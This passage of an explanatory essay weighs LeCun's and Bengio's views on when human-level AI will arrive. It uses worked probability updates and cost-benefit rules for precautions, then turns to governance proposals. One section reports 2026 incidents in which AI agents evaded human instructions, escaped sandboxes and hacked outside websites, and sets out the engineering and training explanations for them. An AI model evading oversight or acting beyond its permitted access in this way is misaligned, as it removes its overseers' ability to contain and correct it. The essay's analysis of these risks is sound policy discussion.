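Someone who began by trusting the skeptic three times as much as the worried expert should now trust the worried expert twice as much as the skeptic, which raises the estimate from 16 to 35 percent.

Anyone who would raise their estimate after a success has to be willing to lower it after a failure. Failure had a probability of 0.4 on the worried expert's view and 0.9 on the skeptic's. A reader who trusted them equally before the failure would now give about 31 percent of the weight to the worried expert and 69 percent to the skeptic, which lowers the weighted average of their estimates to 19 percent.

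This calculation holds each expert's forecast fixed, although both would probably revise theirs. It also assumes that the result is new information. If scores on two benchmarks rise because of the same improvement in training, they should count as roughly one result, since counting them as two would shift too much trust from one expert to the other.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

A precaution is worth taking if

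probability × loss it would avert > cost

The loss averted is the average saving if human-level AI arrives by the end of 2031, allowing for the chance that nothing goes wrong and the chance that the precaution fails. Suppose, again with invented figures, that early human-level AI would have a 10 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, and that a program of safety testing would prevent one in five such disasters. The loss averted is then 0.1 × 0.2 × $5 trillion, or $100 billion. The table shows the most each person should be willing to pay for the program.

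| Whose probability | Chance by end of 2031 | Most it is worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| The skeptic | 5% | $5 billion |
| Someone who trusts the skeptic three times as much | 16% | $16 billion |
| Someone who averages the odds | 19% | $19 billion |
| Someone who averages the probabilities | 27.5% | $27.5 billion |
| The worried expert | 50% | $50 billion |

The skeptic and the worried expert should both support the program if it costs less than $5 billion and both oppose it if it costs more than $50 billion. They disagree only if the cost is between those amounts. So a person who mostly believes LeCun can consistently favor some precautions.

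The averaging method also affects only some decisions. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for two experts, averaging probabilities and averaging odds always give results on the same side of 50 percent. But many precautions are worth taking at much lower probabilities, where the two methods can lead to different decisions. If the program cost $22 billion, for example, someone who averages probabilities would approve it and someone who averages odds would not.

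Critics of precautions can object to every number in the rule:

- **The cost may be higher than it looks.** Delays to new medicines, for example, belong in the calculation along with the price of running the scheme.
- **The precaution may not work.** If the program prevented one disaster in 100 instead of one in five, it would be worth only $250 million to the skeptic.
- **It may concentrate power.** Suppose only three companies could afford to meet the rules, and this added half a percentage point to the chance of a $5 trillion harm from abuse of their power. That is an extra cost of $25 billion, enough to outweigh the program's benefit at a probability of 16 or 19 percent.
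- **Small probabilities can justify anything.** This is the comparison with Pascal's wager, which Bengio rejects.

The last objection is the hardest to answer with arithmetic. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at 1 in 10. The plain average is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket seem worth buying. But another commenter described a case in which the outlier is right. Nine people use only the length of a genetic sequence to estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains it, while the tenth has looked the sequence up and found it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus. The numbers are the same in both cases, so a layperson has to ask where an extreme estimate comes from.

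One safeguard is to repeat the calculation with a tenth of the original probability. A $2 billion program passes this test for someone who starts at 27.5 percent, because it would still be worth $2.75 billion, but it fails for the skeptic, for whom it would be worth only $500 million. Another safeguard is to apply the same rule to disasters the precaution itself could cause, such as a pandemic that AI research might have stopped if it hadn't been delayed. This doesn't remove the problem, but it prevents either side from winning the argument just by imagining a larger catastrophe.

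### What each man wants governments to do

Bengio wants controls on AI similar to those on nuclear arms, according to AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He told AFP that the international community must govern AI through "institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards". A week later, on September 23, 2026, he proposed more specific rules in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe before training it, and again before releasing it. They would need licenses, as makers of medicines and aircraft do, and would have to report security incidents and carry liability insurance.

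The insurance requirement would make insurers put a price on some of the risk that LeCun and Bengio disagree about. An insurer that agreed with LeCun could charge less than its competitors and win their customers, but it would lose money if it was wrong. This could work for damage such as a bank's systems going down for a week, but not for the worst outcomes Bengio fears. No insurer could pay for those, and with no past disasters to study, insurers would have to guess at the probabilities like everyone else.

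LeCun opposes slowing AI development and has compared a treaty on superintelligence to banning jet engines in 1920. Nobody had built a jet engine by then, so officials would have had no design to inspect and might have blocked useful research. The comparison is a good argument against detailed rules for machines that don't exist, but a weaker one against rules for present systems. Governments had already agreed in the Paris Convention of 1919 that aircraft on international flights needed certificates of airworthiness.

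LeCun and Bengio agree more about present systems. When LeCun made the comparison with building jets in Seoul, which 박 reported, he assumed proper safety standards, so he also accepts that they are necessary. The two would probably disagree about who should write the standards and whether a company should have to prove its system safe before training it. Bengio told the Security Council that this work needs "true scientific independence from the companies". According to AFP, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun setting up their own standards body, which wouldn't meet that condition unless outsiders controlled it.

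Bengio listed the concentration of power as one of three global threats, along with misuse and loss of control. His proposals for licenses and insurance could concentrate power further, since large companies can afford both more easily than small ones. He wants democratic oversight to prevent this, but nuclear controls are not an encouraging precedent, because they gave a few countries a lasting privilege.

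### Two readings of the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies reported a series of cases in which agents appeared to evade human instructions, including some in which they hacked outside websites. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that critics of the industry blamed the companies' poor security, while others feared that agents could break away and pursue their own goals.

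LeCun is in the first group, since he blames badly built sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents. He told Forlini that the incidents were "totally preventable" and that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, likewise blamed OpenAI's management for one of the break-ins.

Bengio sees the incidents as early cases of people losing control of AI. In his September post, he traces them to reinforcement learning, which produces systems that search for ways to reach a goal. He adds Stuart Russell's 2019 argument from instrumental convergence. Larger models with more training are better at searching, so Bengio expects that this behavior could become more severe unless developers change how they train their models.

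Both explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions. If poor engineering is the whole problem, better sandboxes should end the incidents even as models improve. If Bengio is right about training, agents will keep trying to escape good sandboxes and will get better at it. Companies would therefore need to count attempts as well as escapes. Bengio has proposed a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting system, which would help outsiders compare the figures.

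An AI can hack without human-level ability in other work, so the incidents are better evidence about danger than about timing. They shouldn't change a forecast for 2031 much.

### Measures that help on either timeline

Some measures have benefits that don't depend on when human-level AI arrives. If *B* stands for those benefits, the rule becomes

*B* + probability × loss averted > cost

If a precaution's benefits apart from advanced AI (*B*) exceed its cost, people can justify it without first settling how near human-level AI is. For example, a hospital that practices working without its computers for a day is better prepared for an ordinary hacker or a power cut, as well as for a runaway AI agent.

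People with very different timelines have agreed on several such measures. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in late 2025, brought together three forecasters and two computer scientists. The forecasters' median dates for an AI that can do virtually everything people can do were 2030, 2033 and 2035. The computer scientists expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. All five supported independent audits of leading AI systems, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

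Their agreement on forecasts has held up less well. All five expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but the AI proofs of 2026 have already contradicted this in mathematics. Both sides can be wrong at once, which is partly why policies that work on either timeline are useful.

The Brussels think tank CFG looked for such policies more systematically in *AI Preparedness*. Evaluators judged more than 40 proposals for Europe against five possible futures, from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI automates its own development. The 20 they kept include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure against hackers, and funding basic safety research. The list also includes building more computing infrastructure, which someone with Bengio's worries might see as a drawback because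 it could speed up the race he wants to slow.

The table compares some measures that are useful either way with others that depend on early arrival.

| Measure | If human-level AI comes by 2031 | If it comes in 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger defenses against hacking | Limit what a runaway agent can reach | Still stop criminals and simpler agents |
| Shared reports of AI incidents | Give early warning of lost control | Help engineers fix ordinary faults |
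| AI experts in government | Help officials act in time | Help them write better rules for everyday AI |
| Safety tests for superhuman language models | Could prevent a disaster | May not fit the design that succeeds |
| A halt of several years to the largest training runs | Gives safety research time to catch up | Delays useful products for little gain |

Measures in the last two rows are worthwhile only if they are cheap or early arrival is fairly likely. It may also be better to wait for more evidence before adopting them. Suppose a halt would cost $30 billion and avert a loss of $100 billion if human-level AI arrived by the end of 2031. If the probability of that is 27.5 percent, the halt would avert an expected loss of $27.5 billion, which is less than its cost. But next year's test has a 35 percent chance of raising the probability to about 44 percent, and the halt would then be worth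 $13.6 billion more than it cost. If the halt would work just as well a year later, being able to decide after the test is worth about $4.75 billion today (0.35 × $13.6 billion).

A government could reasonably spend up to that amount on preparing to act quickly, for example by passing a law that takes effect only if AI reaches a certain level of ability. Bengio and his co-authors proposed measures of this kind in 2024. LeCun could accept such a law without changing his forecast, since he doesn't expect AI to reach that level for years. But waiting is a bad plan for measures that take years to set up, such as a treaty and the inspectors to enforce it.
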